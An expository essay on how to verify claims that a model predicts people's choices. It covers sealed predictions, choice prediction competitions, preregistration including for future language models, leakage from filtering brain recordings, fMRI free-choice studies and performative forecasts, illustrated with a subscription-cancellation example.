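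The date of the choice needs independent evidence too. Suppose a subscriber cancels on 28 March, and the service seals a "prediction" on 30 March, then logs the cancellation as 5 April. The seal is genuine and its date is correct, but the service already knew the answer. An auditor could detect this from the subscriber's confirmation email. In a laboratory, the third party who dates the seal could also run the session where people choose.

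A hash also can't show how the service arrived at its prediction. An employee might have phoned the subscribers and asked about their plans. If the service seals the program and its inputs along with the predictions, the auditor can rerun the program and check whether it produces the same predictions.

### Sealing many predictions and opening one

Someone who tosses a coin for each of ten two-way choices has one chance in 1,024 of getting them all right. If they toss coins for *k* separate lists, the chance that at least one list is perfect is

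1 − (1 − 1/1,024)^*k*.

| Lists sealed | Chance that at least one is perfect |
| --- | --- |
| 1 random list | 0.1% |
| 100 random lists | 9.3% |
| 1,024 random lists | 63% |
| All 1,024 possible lists | 100% |

The probability in the third row is below 100% because random lists sometimes repeat each other and miss some possibilities. In every row, the predictor can open the best list without disclosing the others. Its hash will match, and its date will be earlier than the choices. Even an imperfect list can impress people. With 100 random lists, the chance that at least one gets nine or more right is 66%.

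The service could also seal a separate prediction for each person and open only the correct ones, or run an honest test every month for a year and publish only the best month. Both are forms of the selection path.

The remedy is to count the sealed predictions publicly and require the predictor to open them all. A predictor who had to open all 100 random lists would show an average of five correct choices out of ten. But a registry doesn't necessarily provide such a count. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues explain in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) that the research registries AsPredicted and OSF let researchers keep a timestamped document private until they choose to release it. A predictor could therefore file 100 private documents and release only one, or spread them over several registries and names.

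The service can avoid that suspicion by announcing before April that the test consists of one seal and saying where it is registered. No other seal counts, and if the service doesn't open the announced one, every prediction in it counts as wrong. Putting all 2,000 predictions in one file also helps, because outsiders need the whole file to check the hash.

### Before the choice, or before the result came out?

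People often confuse the claim that a prediction was sealed before the person chose with the claim that it was sealed before anyone disclosed the choice, and that disclosure may have come weeks after the choice. Under the second claim, the person had already chosen when the prediction was sealed, so the test is fair only if everyone who knew the choice kept it secret.

Ido Erev, a behavioural scientist at the Technion in Israel, and his colleagues have organised choice prediction competitions. In each one, the organisers ran an experiment on how people choose, published the data, and invited other researchers to predict the results of a second experiment with new problems. *A Choice Prediction Competition* (Erev, Ert and colleagues, 2009) describes the first competition, held in 2008. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues,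 2019) describes the 2018 competition, which had separate tracks for groups and individuals.

| Competition | When people chose | Entries due | Results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2008 | May 2008 | 1 September | Organisers first looked on 2 September |
| 2015 | Planned for March 2015 | 17 May | 20 May |
| 2018, groups | June–July 2018 | 24 July | After the deadline |
| 2018, individuals | May–June 2017 | 24 July 2018 | After the deadline |

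The 2015 dates come from the call for entries by Erev, Ert and Plonsky, *Put your model where your mouth is*, and from the competition's log, *News and updates* (Erev, Ert and Plonsky, 2015). March was only the planned date and may have slipped. The call for the next competition, *2018 Choice Prediction Competition (CPC18)* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues), scheduled the group experiment for March and April and the deadline for 12 May, but both came more than two months later than planned.

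The organizers of two other competitions planned to hold back their results, according to the Hebrew University of Jerusalem's *Choice Prediction Competition*, an overview of the series. The organizers of one planned to run its experiment in May 2010 and promised to keep the results secret until September. The organizers of the other promised to reveal nothing before its deadline of 1 December 2011.

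The 2008 entries therefore support only the second claim. People had made their choices more than three months before the deadline, and outsiders have to trust the organisers' statement that they didn't look at the results until the day after. The same goes for the 2018 individual track, where the choices were a year old. In the 2018 group track, people had made many, perhaps all, of the choices by the deadline.

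Some predictions in these competitions meet the stronger standard. On 1 April 2008, a month before the second experiment began, the organisers posted several of their own models as working programs. In 2018 researchers could submit an extra early entry by the end of January, months before anyone faced the new problems. Even if someone had leaked the results in July, it couldn't have affected those entries.

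The 2018 organisers also kept the problems secret. Entrants in the group track had to submit a program that could predict choices for any problem of the given type. They saw the 60 test problems only on the day after the deadline, then ran their programs themselves and reported the predictions. The organisers checked that the programs of the top ten entries produced the reported numbers. This check could also have exposed a program with the answers written into it.

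Outsiders can recompute much of the scoring because the organisers released the raw choices. *Raw data for CPC2015* (2017) contains over 330,000 choices, and *All raw data for CPC18*, which includes the 2015 data, contains 694,500. These files don't show who had access to the results before the deadline. If the organisers had published a hash of the results as soon as the experiment ended, they could have proved that nobody later changed the data to suit a favoured entry, but not that nobody leaked the results.

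### What the competitions found

The 2008 competition used simple gambles. In one problem, people could lose 3.2 shekels for certain, or take a gamble with a 97% chance of losing 3.3 and a 3% chance of losing 10.5. 10% took the gamble. Entrants predicted the percentage who would take the gamble in each of 60 problems, and the organisers averaged the squared differences between the predicted and actual percentages, written as decimals. A prediction of 34% for this problem would have a squared error of (0.34 − 0.10)² = 0.058.

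Fourteen teams submitted 23 models to three contests. In one contest, people read a description of the gamble. In the other two, they learned about it from experience, either by sampling the options before a single choice or by choosing repeatedly.

The organisers translated the scores into an *equivalent number of observations*, the number of people they would have to observe to predict the next person as well as the model does. Let *S*² be the variance of individual choices within a problem, and *MSE* the model's mean squared error in predicting single choices. The average of *n* observed people predicts the next person with an expected squared error of *S*² + *S*²/*n*. Setting that equal to *MSE* gives

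*n* = *S*² / (*MSE* − *S*²).

If *S*² is 0.20 and the model's error is 0.21, for example, the model is worth 20 observed people.

A regression won the contest for described gambles, with predictions about as accurate as the average of 56 people's choices. But one of the organisers' own models, a version of a psychological theory called prospect theory, was as accurate as the average of 81 people's choices. It was also among the models posted before anyone in the second experiment had chosen, so the best forecast reported for this contest also has the strongest evidence that it was made without knowing the choices. The regression had fitted the first experiment better than the organisers' model but predicted the second one worse, so a test on known choices alone would have picked the wrong model.

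Erev and colleagues tested human intuition by asking 32 Harvard students to predict the same percentages after playing the gambles for real money. The median student's predictions were less accurate than an estimate based on observing two people's choices. The 34% in the example above was the students' average guess.

The 2015 competition attracted 25 models. The rules in *The Basic Task* (Erev, Ert and Plonsky) required a model to reproduce 14 known patterns in human choice to qualify. Ten days before the deadline, the organisers announced that some people had taken part twice in the experiments that supplied the training data. They found that removing the repeat sessions made almost no difference.

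In the 2018 group track, 46 teams registered and 20 models arrived in time. The models had to predict how often 240 people would pick one of two options in each of 60 problems, in five successive blocks of trials. The winner, a machine-learning model that used several psychological theories as inputs, predicted as accurately as the average choices of 23.7 people would. A purely psychological model came second with a score of 22.7, and the only entry that used no psychological theory came 16th with 15.2. The first two places are practically a tie, since 14 of the entries did not do significantly worse than the winner.

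All these scores measure predictions about groups. If a program predicts that 70% of people will take a gamble, and 14 out of 20 do, its prediction is exactly right, but it hasn't identified which people would take it. The other 2018 track tested whether models could predict individuals' choices. The organisers picked 30 people from the 2017 experiment and withheld their choices in five problems each. Entrants could study what each of the 30 chose in 25 other problems, and what at least 90 other people chose in the withheld ones.

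None of the twelve entries did better than predicting that each person would behave like the average person. The winning entry was little more than a version of that average. Plonsky and colleagues report that they also found the average surprisingly hard to beat by a large margin. These were choices between artificial gambles in 2017, and subscribers with years of listening history may be easier to tell apart. But the result shows why a company can't use good sealed forecasts of cancellation rates as evidence that it can predict what a particular customer will do.

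### A sealed plan is different from a sealed prediction

Many researchers preregister their studies by filing a dated plan before they analyse the data. Such a plan fixes only the procedure, so if a prediction service seals nothing else, outsiders have to trust that it followed the plan. Sealing the predictions themselves fixes the final answers, so it no longer matters how often the service changed its model beforehand.

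But a service that seals its answers without a plan still has too much freedom in scoring them. In May it could decide to leave out subscribers on family plans, count people who merely paused their accounts as cancellations, or report accuracy instead of the Brier score. Hofman and colleagues describe how much such decisions can matter in predicting the spread of social-media posts. Researchers can be right almost 100% of the time about whether a post will get at least ten reposts, because very few posts do, but they explain only about 35% of the variation when they use the same data to predict the number of reposts.

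A timestamp doesn't help if the plan is vague. In *How To Properly Preregister A Study*, Joe Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn (2017) criticise one "preregistration" that was just a dated summary of the project. They want a plan to settle every decision that a sceptical reader might suspect the researchers of making afterwards. A plan to exclude "participants who are distracted" lets researchers decide later who was distracted, so it should give a precise rule, such as excluding those who fail at least two of three comprehension questions. They also warn against adding background that researchers couldn't exploit, because it makes the paper harder to check against the plan.

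Preregistration has to be more flexible for predictive models than for experiments, because developers usually try several methods before settling on one. Hofman and colleagues therefore split their template into two parts. Before training any model, researchers state the question, the outcome, the features, how they will create the training and test sets and transform the data, the measure of success, and the simpler methods they will compare against. After choosing a model, but before testing it, they record its exact settings, any departures from the first part, and whether they have ever looked at the test data.

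Six PhD students in machine learning tried the template. Each had 90 minutes to predict depression among American teenagers from survey answers. Beforehand, the students received training data with the outcomes shuffled, so that they could learn what the variables looked like but not which ones predicted depression. Several had to be reminded to commit to specific decisions. One student planned to replace missing values with the average and later came to prefer the most common value, but kept to the plan.

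The researchers then asked the six students, who had all just been told what preregistration was for, what they would do if the test score came out lower than expected. Three said they would respect the plan. The other three described steps, such as adjusting the model and testing it again, that could make the final score misleading unless fully reported. With six people and no comparison group, the trial can't show whether the form improves research, but it suggests that filling it in is not enough to teach people to use test data only once.

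In *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, a blog post about this work, Jessica Hullman warns against treating preregistration as a mark of good science. Researchers could lie about whether they had already trained a model, or use a different test set from the one they describe, so "it's still an honor system". This is a particular weakness when the data already exist. If people haven't yet made the choices being predicted, researchers can't look at the answers first.

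A precise plan also makes a failed prediction hard to explain away. Fukushima (2026), in *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding*, studied how groups of 32 language-model agents, rather than people, settle disputes about factual claims. Fukushima registered a prediction that groups starting with few correct agents would agree on the wrong answer in no more than 20% of runs once each agent read fewer than about 6.4 of the others' messages on average. As the agents read fewer messages, the share of wrong outcomes fell only from 98% to 75%, so the prediction failed.

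Fukushima then found that the theory fitted the results if it allowed for how the wording of each claim swayed the agents. That explanation came after the runs, so it needed a new test. In a later experiment with another language model, the theory predicted the right type of outcome in 15 of 16 conditions. Fukushima had registered the rule for selecting the claims, but recalculated the reported predictions after the experiment with the final version of the method. The 15 matches are encouraging, but weaker evidence than if the predictions had been fixed in advance.

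### Registering before the next model exists

Registration is less effective when researchers use a public language model, because they can try dozens of prompts, keep the one that gives the result they want, and only then file a plan. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose a way round this in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*. Researchers develop their prompts on current models, register the procedure along with rules for which future models qualify, and then run it on the first qualifying model released afterwards, so they can't have tuned their prompts to that model.

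To test the idea, the researchers used two tasks in which there was nothing to find. In one, models had to spot AI-written texts among scientific reviews from 2020, before AI writing tools were widely available. In the other, models judged which of two consecutive days in a food diary had fewer calories. The second day should be lower about half the time. The researchers ran 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models from four companies. They counted a false finding if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or picked the second day at least 53% of the time.

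Combinations that produced a false finding on one model did not produce one on the next model in 73.9% of cases for the reviews and 72.7% for the diaries. The researchers also registered their own experiment on 25 March 2026. Seven combinations had produced false findings on the previous model, and six of them did not do so on Grok 4.20, the first qualifying model released after the registration.

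The figure for the diaries may be partly due to luck. The test used 100 pairs of days, and a model that guessed at random would score 53% or higher about three times in ten. Some of the original false findings could therefore have been flukes, which would usually disappear on a second attempt, even with the same model. In both tasks, more than a quarter of the false findings remained after the change of model, so the method reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

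The newer model's training data must not include the human choices it is asked to predict either. If the music service registers its prompts in March and the next qualifying model comes out in July, the service should use that model to predict August's cancellations rather than April's, and seal the predictions before August begins.

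## When exactly does a person choose, and what can pass between person and predictor?

Snapshots, date splits and seals all depend on knowing when a person decides, because the data or the prediction must be fixed before then. But logs record actions, such as a click, a key press or a submitted form, and a person may decide long before acting.

The first music subscriber cancelled on Thursday 5 March at 10:00, 25 hours after the model's prediction was due. If she had decided on Monday evening, after her call about the price, and waited until Thursday to copy her playlists, the prediction would have come a day and a half after her decision. All the timestamps are correct, and the model used only what the company knew at the time.

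### Forecasting a decision or detecting one

Let *d* be the moment a person decides, *c* the moment they act, and *p* the moment the model makes its prediction. If *p* < *d*, the model is forecasting a decision. If *d* ≤ *p* < *c*, it is detecting a decision already made and forecasting that the person will carry it out.

The log gives only *c*, but other records can sometimes narrow down *d*. If the subscriber told a support agent on Monday that she would leave on Thursday, she had decided by Monday, though she could still have changed her mind. If she asked on Tuesday what a yearly plan would cost, she was probably still undecided. Some people go back and forth for weeks, and for them no single moment is the right value for *d*.

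The service doesn't always need to know *d*. It can honestly say that its model predicts cancellations a day ahead whether or not the customers have already decided, and that is all a finance department needs to estimate next week's income. To claim that the model predicts customers' decisions before they make them, the service needs evidence that they hadn't decided yet. The difference also matters for discounts, which are more likely to persuade someone who is still undecided than someone who has already signed up with a rival.

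The service could get that evidence by asking a random sample of subscribers each week whether they plan to leave, keeping the answers out of the model, and scoring the model separately on those who said no. Some people will lie or not know, and being asked may prompt a few to consider leaving.

### The robot that always wins

*High-speed Human / Robot Hand Interaction System* (Katsuki, Yamakawa and Ishikawa, 2015) describes a robot hand built at the University of Tokyo that beats people at rock-paper-scissors. The paper claims a winning rate of 100%. A camera system checks the shape of the person's hand every 2 milliseconds. The program turns each image into black and white, finds a fingertip, and scans a line a few pixels away from it. The number of changes between black and white along that line indicates how many fingers are extended. The robot then makes the shape that wins.

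| Time since the person's hand began to change shape | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 0 ms | The person starts to form rock, paper or scissors. |
| About 30 ms | The robot's hand starts to move. |
| About 60 ms | The person's hand is finished, and so is the robot's. |

The two hands seem to the person to move together because a 30 ms delay is too short to see. If we defined the decision time as the moment the person's hand finishes its gesture, the robot would have "predicted" the choice 30 ms ahead. But the person had already chosen and was showing the choice, so this is a clear example of the cue path.

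The robot's method would fail if it had to commit to a move before the person's hand began to change, because the camera would have nothing to recognise. Against someone who plays at random, the robot would then win a third of the games, lose a third and draw the rest. Against someone with habits, a program using data from their earlier games might win more often by actually forecasting their moves. Katsuki and colleagues attribute their robot's wins to speed and don't claim to forecast anything. A poster from the University of Tokyo (2026) likewise presents the robot as an example of very fast interaction between people and machines.

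Setting the deadline before any visible movement doesn't guarantee a forecast either, because the brain prepares a movement before the body makes it. *Vacillation, indecision and hesitation in moment-by-moment decoding of monkey motor cortex* describes a program that used recordings from motor areas of the brain to identify which of two targets a monkey would reach for. In the larger datasets, it was right on 96% of free choices for one monkey and 88% for the other, using data up to 200 ms before the movement began. The researchers had trained the program on trials with only one possible target. It worked almost as well on free choices because activity in these areas was similar before the same movement in both kinds of trial. The program was therefore mostly detecting a planned movement, whether or not the monkey had chosen it.

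### Filters that carry later signals backwards

Filtering a brain recording can also mix later information into earlier values. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures small voltages on the scalp hundreds of times a second, and researchers usually filter the signal to keep only certain frequencies. A *causal* filter computes each new value from the current and earlier measurements, which delays the waves. Many researchers cancel this delay by running the filter a second time, from the end of the recording to the beginning. Every value then also depends on later measurements.

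The table shows this with a simple filter, in which each filtered value is half the current measurement plus half the previous filtered value. A sound at time 0 produces a single spike of 16, with no signal before it.

| Time | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Measured signal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Filtered forwards | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
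| Filtered forwards, then backwards | 0.7 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

After the second pass, the brain seems to respond before the sound. If it responds more strongly to sounds that people notice, a program could use the values at −3 to −1 to "predict" whether a person will notice the sound.

Zoefel and Heil (2013), in *Detection of Near-Threshold Sounds is Independent of EEG Phase in Common Frequency Bands*, found this error in a real experiment. Earlier studies had reported that people are more likely to notice a faint signal at certain points in the cycle of their slow brain waves. To test this with sounds, the researchers played tones lasting about 12 ms, so faint that people heard only half of them. Listeners pressed a button whenever they heard one. In the first experiment, which used data from 20 people, the tones came at irregular intervals. For each tone, the researchers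 estimated where the listener's brain waves were in their cycle when the tone began.

They first did this with methods that used only data from before the tone. For waves of 1 to 4 cycles per second, people detected about 50% of the tones at every point in the cycle. They then ran the same filter forwards and backwards over two seconds of data centred on the tone. With this method, detection seemed to vary from about 40% at the worst point in the cycle to 60% at the best, similar to the results of several earlier studies.

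The difference came from the brain's response to the tones. When people heard a tone, the voltage dipped after about 200 ms and peaked after about 400 ms. When they missed it, the response was almost flat. The backward pass spread this difference back in time, so the estimated brain waves before the tone depended on whether the person would hear it.

To confirm this, Zoefel and Heil created 20,000 artificial recordings in which the waves had no connection with detection. They added the average response for heard tones to about half of the recordings and the response for missed tones to the rest. The two-way filter produced nearly the same false pattern seen in the real data, and the causal filter produced none. Faster waves (7 to 12 cycles per second) showed no effect with either filter, probably because the response to a tone consists mostly of slow waves.

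The result shows that the filter alone can produce an effect of that size. It doesn't prove the earlier findings false, since some of those studies used other senses or played the faint sounds over background noise.

A researcher can prevent the error by cutting the recording at the prediction time before filtering it, or by using a causal filter. Mill, Hamilton and colleagues (2022) used causal filters in *Network modeling of dynamic brain interactions predicts emergence of neural information* because their model uses past brain activity to predict later activity, and a two-way filter could have put some of the later activity into the model's inputs.

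Filtering is one of many steps in cleaning EEG data. Kessler, Enge and Skeide (2025), in *How EEG preprocessing shapes decoding performance*, processed recordings of 40 people from seven experiments in 2,592 ways. They then trained programs to decode the recordings, which means telling from the EEG, for example, whether a person was looking at a face or a car, or pressing a left or a right button.

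With some combinations of steps, decoding succeeded even in the *baseline*, the short period before the event. Before a picture appears, the brain should contain little or no information about its content. The researchers consider two-way filters a likely cause, but they used such filters throughout, so the study can't show how much of the effect would disappear without them. Subtracting a straight line fitted to the whole recording also made baseline decoding more likely in most experiments. That step also uses later data, because the line's slope depends on what happens after the event.

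Kessler and colleagues recommend always decoding the baseline as well, to expose such errors. This check is less useful for free choices, because a person may already be leaning towards one button before pressing it, so decoding before the press could be genuine.

Removing signals from muscles and eyes also lowered accuracy. The drop from removing muscle signals was especially large for button presses, because pressing with the left hand involves different muscles from pressing with the right. A program given the uncorrected data can use those muscle signals instead of brain activity, much as the Tokyo robot uses the shape of the hand. But the correction may also have removed some real brain signals, so muscle activity may not account for the whole drop.

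### Brain scans and free choices

The best-known claim that brain activity reveals a choice in advance comes from *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (Soon, Brass and colleagues, 2008). People lay in a scanner and watched letters that changed every half second. Whenever they felt the urge, they pressed a button with their left or right hand. They then reported which letter had been on the screen when they decided. In about nine out of ten cases, they placed the decision within the second before the press.

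The scanner used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow brain activity by a few seconds. It took one image every two seconds. The researchers trained a program to distinguish the patterns that preceded left and right presses, and tested it separately on small regions across much of the brain. One region at the front of the brain carried information about the choice 7 seconds before the reported decision. Given the delay in blood oxygen changes, the underlying brain activity may have come up to 10 seconds before the decision.

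*Sequential dependencies between trials in free choice tasks* (Allefeld, Soon and colleagues, 2013) gives the accuracy as up to around 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. A later study with more detailed scans, *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI*, reached up to 57%.

Neither figure describes a live prediction. The researchers found the moment "7 seconds before" by counting back from each button press. A live system wouldn't know when the press was coming, so it would have to make a new prediction every few seconds and would often get the timing wrong. Allefeld and colleagues explain that the program also classified estimates that combined all the choices of one kind in a five-minute run, which contained only about ten presses, rather than single choices. To produce those estimates, the researchers had to know which button the person had pressed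 each time. Accuracy for single presses would probably be lower, because combining several scans reduces noise.

The 60% figure also comes from the regions where the program did best, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high. Chance is still unlikely to explain the whole result, because the researchers corrected their significance test for the number of places and times they had searched.

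The decision time is also uncertain, because it depends on people's reports. Someone might lean towards the left button for several seconds but report deciding only when they feel ready to press. To limit this problem, Soon and colleagues asked people to press immediately after deciding, and excluded one person who reported deciding more than 1.5 seconds before the press in about a quarter of cases. They also argue that an early conscious decision would have shown up in the motor cortex, which controls movement, but it carried information about the choice only around the time of the press. This is good evidence that people had not already finished planning which hand to move, but weaker evidence that they had no vague preference.

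The researchers said in a press release on the German science news service idw that they didn't yet know where the brain makes the final decision, or whether a person can still reverse a decision the brain has prepared. If so, the scan shows a tendency rather than a decision. A fair description is that brain activity contains weak information about some simple choices several seconds before people report making them.

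A conference abstract by Jeay Bizot (2023) reports a different result using EEG, which measures brain activity faster than fMRI. The study compared choices that people had been told to make, had planned in advance, or made at the last possible moment. Brain activity began to change at least a second before spontaneous movements, but a program could do no better than chance at identifying which option people would spontaneously choose until very close to the movement. EEG may miss the patterns that fMRI picks up, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

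### What the previous choice predicts

People are bad at choosing at random. They switch too often, because a long run of the same choice doesn't feel random to them. Lages, Boyle and Jaworska (2013), in *Flipping a coin in your head without monitoring outcomes?*, give the example of someone who chooses ten times between adding (A) and subtracting (S) two numbers:

S, A, A, A, S, A, S, A, S, S

The sequence has five As and five Ss, but the person switched after three of the five As and three of the four Ss that were followed by another choice. Someone who always predicts a switch therefore gets six of the last nine choices right. With a coin toss for the first choice, the expected accuracy over all ten is 65%. This example finds the rule and tests it on the same choices, which favors the rule, so a real study has to test it on other choices.

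Lages and Jaworska (2012), in *How Predictable are "Spontaneous Decisions" and "Hidden Intentions"?*, repeated the button experiment with 20 students and no scanner. They trained a program to predict each press from the one before. For the 12 students whose left and right presses were balanced enough to meet the original study's standard, the program was right 61.6% of the time, about as often as predictions from the brain scans. For 19 of the 20 students, it was right 55.4% of the time, which is not significantly better than chance; the other student's choices were too one-sided to train the program. Lages and Jaworska write that their results are not enough to dismiss the scans.

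Allefeld and colleagues then analysed the button presses from the original experiment. The 12 people had switched buttons about 65% of the time, and each press predicted the next with an average accuracy of 64%. They warn against comparing the 64% directly with the 60% from the scans, because the 64% is for single choices.

The objection is that the scans might have detected a trace of the previous press, which would then predict the next one because people tend to switch. Soon, Allefeld and colleagues (2014), in *Predictive brain signals best predict upcoming and not previous choices*, replied that such a trace would have to be extremely clear. Suppose a scan identifies the previous choice with accuracy *q*, and the person switches 65% of the time. A program that predicts a switch every time is right about the next choice with probability

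0.65 · *q* + 0.35 · (1 − *q*).

To reach 60%, *q* would have to be about 83%. The calculation is rough, since the scan results don't refer to single choices. But it shows that the scans should reveal the previous choice much better than the next one. The researchers tested this by training the same program to identify the previous choice from the same brain activity. They found no information about the previous choice in any of the regions. The original analysis, which decoded the upcoming choice, was significantly more accurate.

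This is a strong reply to the idea of a simple leftover signal, but it doesn't show that the scans reveal anything a longer record of the person's choices would not. Someone following a loose pattern, such as "never more than two in a row", might prepare the next press when their brain no longer holds a clear trace of the last one. Soon and colleagues agree that the brain activity in neighbouring trials must be related in some way.

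Using previous choices is not leakage, because they are known before the next choice. But if a program reaches 64% accuracy on the same task without scans, then 60% with scans is no evidence that the scans add anything. Lages and colleagues recommend comparing the accuracy with what a person's habits alone would give, or analysing the choices that follow a left press separately from those that follow a right press. Within each group the previous press is always the same, so it can't help the program. Researchers could also train one program on past choices alone and another on past choices and scans, then test both on the same new choices. With only about ten presses per run, such tests would need much more data than the original experiment collected.

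### When the prediction reaches the person

Information can also pass from the predictor to the person (the influence path). Machine-learning researchers call a prediction *performative* if publishing it or acting on it changes the outcome being predicted.

Suppose the music service publishes a forecast *f* of the share of subscribers who will cancel next month. Without any forecast, 2% would leave. But news that others are leaving makes some people reconsider, so the actual share is

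*r(f)* = 2% + 0.5 · *f*.

If the service publishes 2%, then 3% leave. If it corrects its next forecast to 3%, then 3.5% leave. Further corrections move the forecast toward 4%, where it stays, because a forecast of 4% causes 4% to leave. Such a forecast is called *stable*. It would be accurate every month, but twice as many people would leave as would have left if the service had published nothing.

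Some people do the opposite of what they are told they will do. If someone always presses the right button after hearing "left" and the left button after hearing "right", every prediction announced to them will be wrong, no matter how good the predictor is. The same predictor could be correct every time if the person never heard its predictions.

An experimenter who knows the prediction can influence the person without telling them anything. The experimenter might glance at the predicted button, or start the next trial a little sooner when the person's hand moves towards it. If this makes one choice in five match the prediction, and the other predictions are right half the time, the predictions will be right 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60% of the time. This can't explain the 2008 brain scan results, because the researchers trained and tested their program after people had already made their choices,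 but it could happen in experiments that make predictions live.

A laboratory needs to keep each prediction secret from the person, because they could follow or defy it, and from everyone who deals with the person, because they could steer the choice. The simplest way to do both is to have a computer seal each prediction automatically and show it to nobody until the session ends. The screen, sounds and timing must also be the same whatever the computer predicts, or the equipment could steer the person as an experimenter might.

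Neither precaution stops information about the choice from reaching the predictor. The Tokyo robot could keep its planned move secret from everyone and still win by watching the person's hand. To prevent that, the laboratory also has to cut off the predictor's inputs before the person shows any sign of the choice.

A company that acts on its predictions can't take both precautions. If it sends a discount to everyone the model flags, the prediction reaches those people through the offer, even if the email never mentions it. If a support agent phones them instead, the agent knows that something is different about these customers. To hide the prediction completely, the company would have to treat everyone the same, and then it would have no use for the prediction.

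The service can still measure the model's accuracy by leaving some flagged people alone. If the model flags 500 subscribers, for example, the service can randomly pick 250 to receive the discount and hide the flags of the other 250 from its staff.

| Flagged subscribers | Number | Cancelled | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Received the discount | 250 | 50 | 20% |
| Left alone | 250 | 75 | 30% |
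| All | 500 | 125 | 25% |

The second row shows how often flagged people cancel when nobody acts on the prediction, so it is the right row for judging the model. The difference between the first two rows is the effect of the discount. If the service scored all 500 people together, it would underestimate the model because the discount had kept some of them from leaving. To learn this, the service loses about 25 customers whom a discount would have kept. The comparison also depends on the two groups staying separate, since subscribers who hear about a friend's discount may ask for one or leave because they didn't get it.
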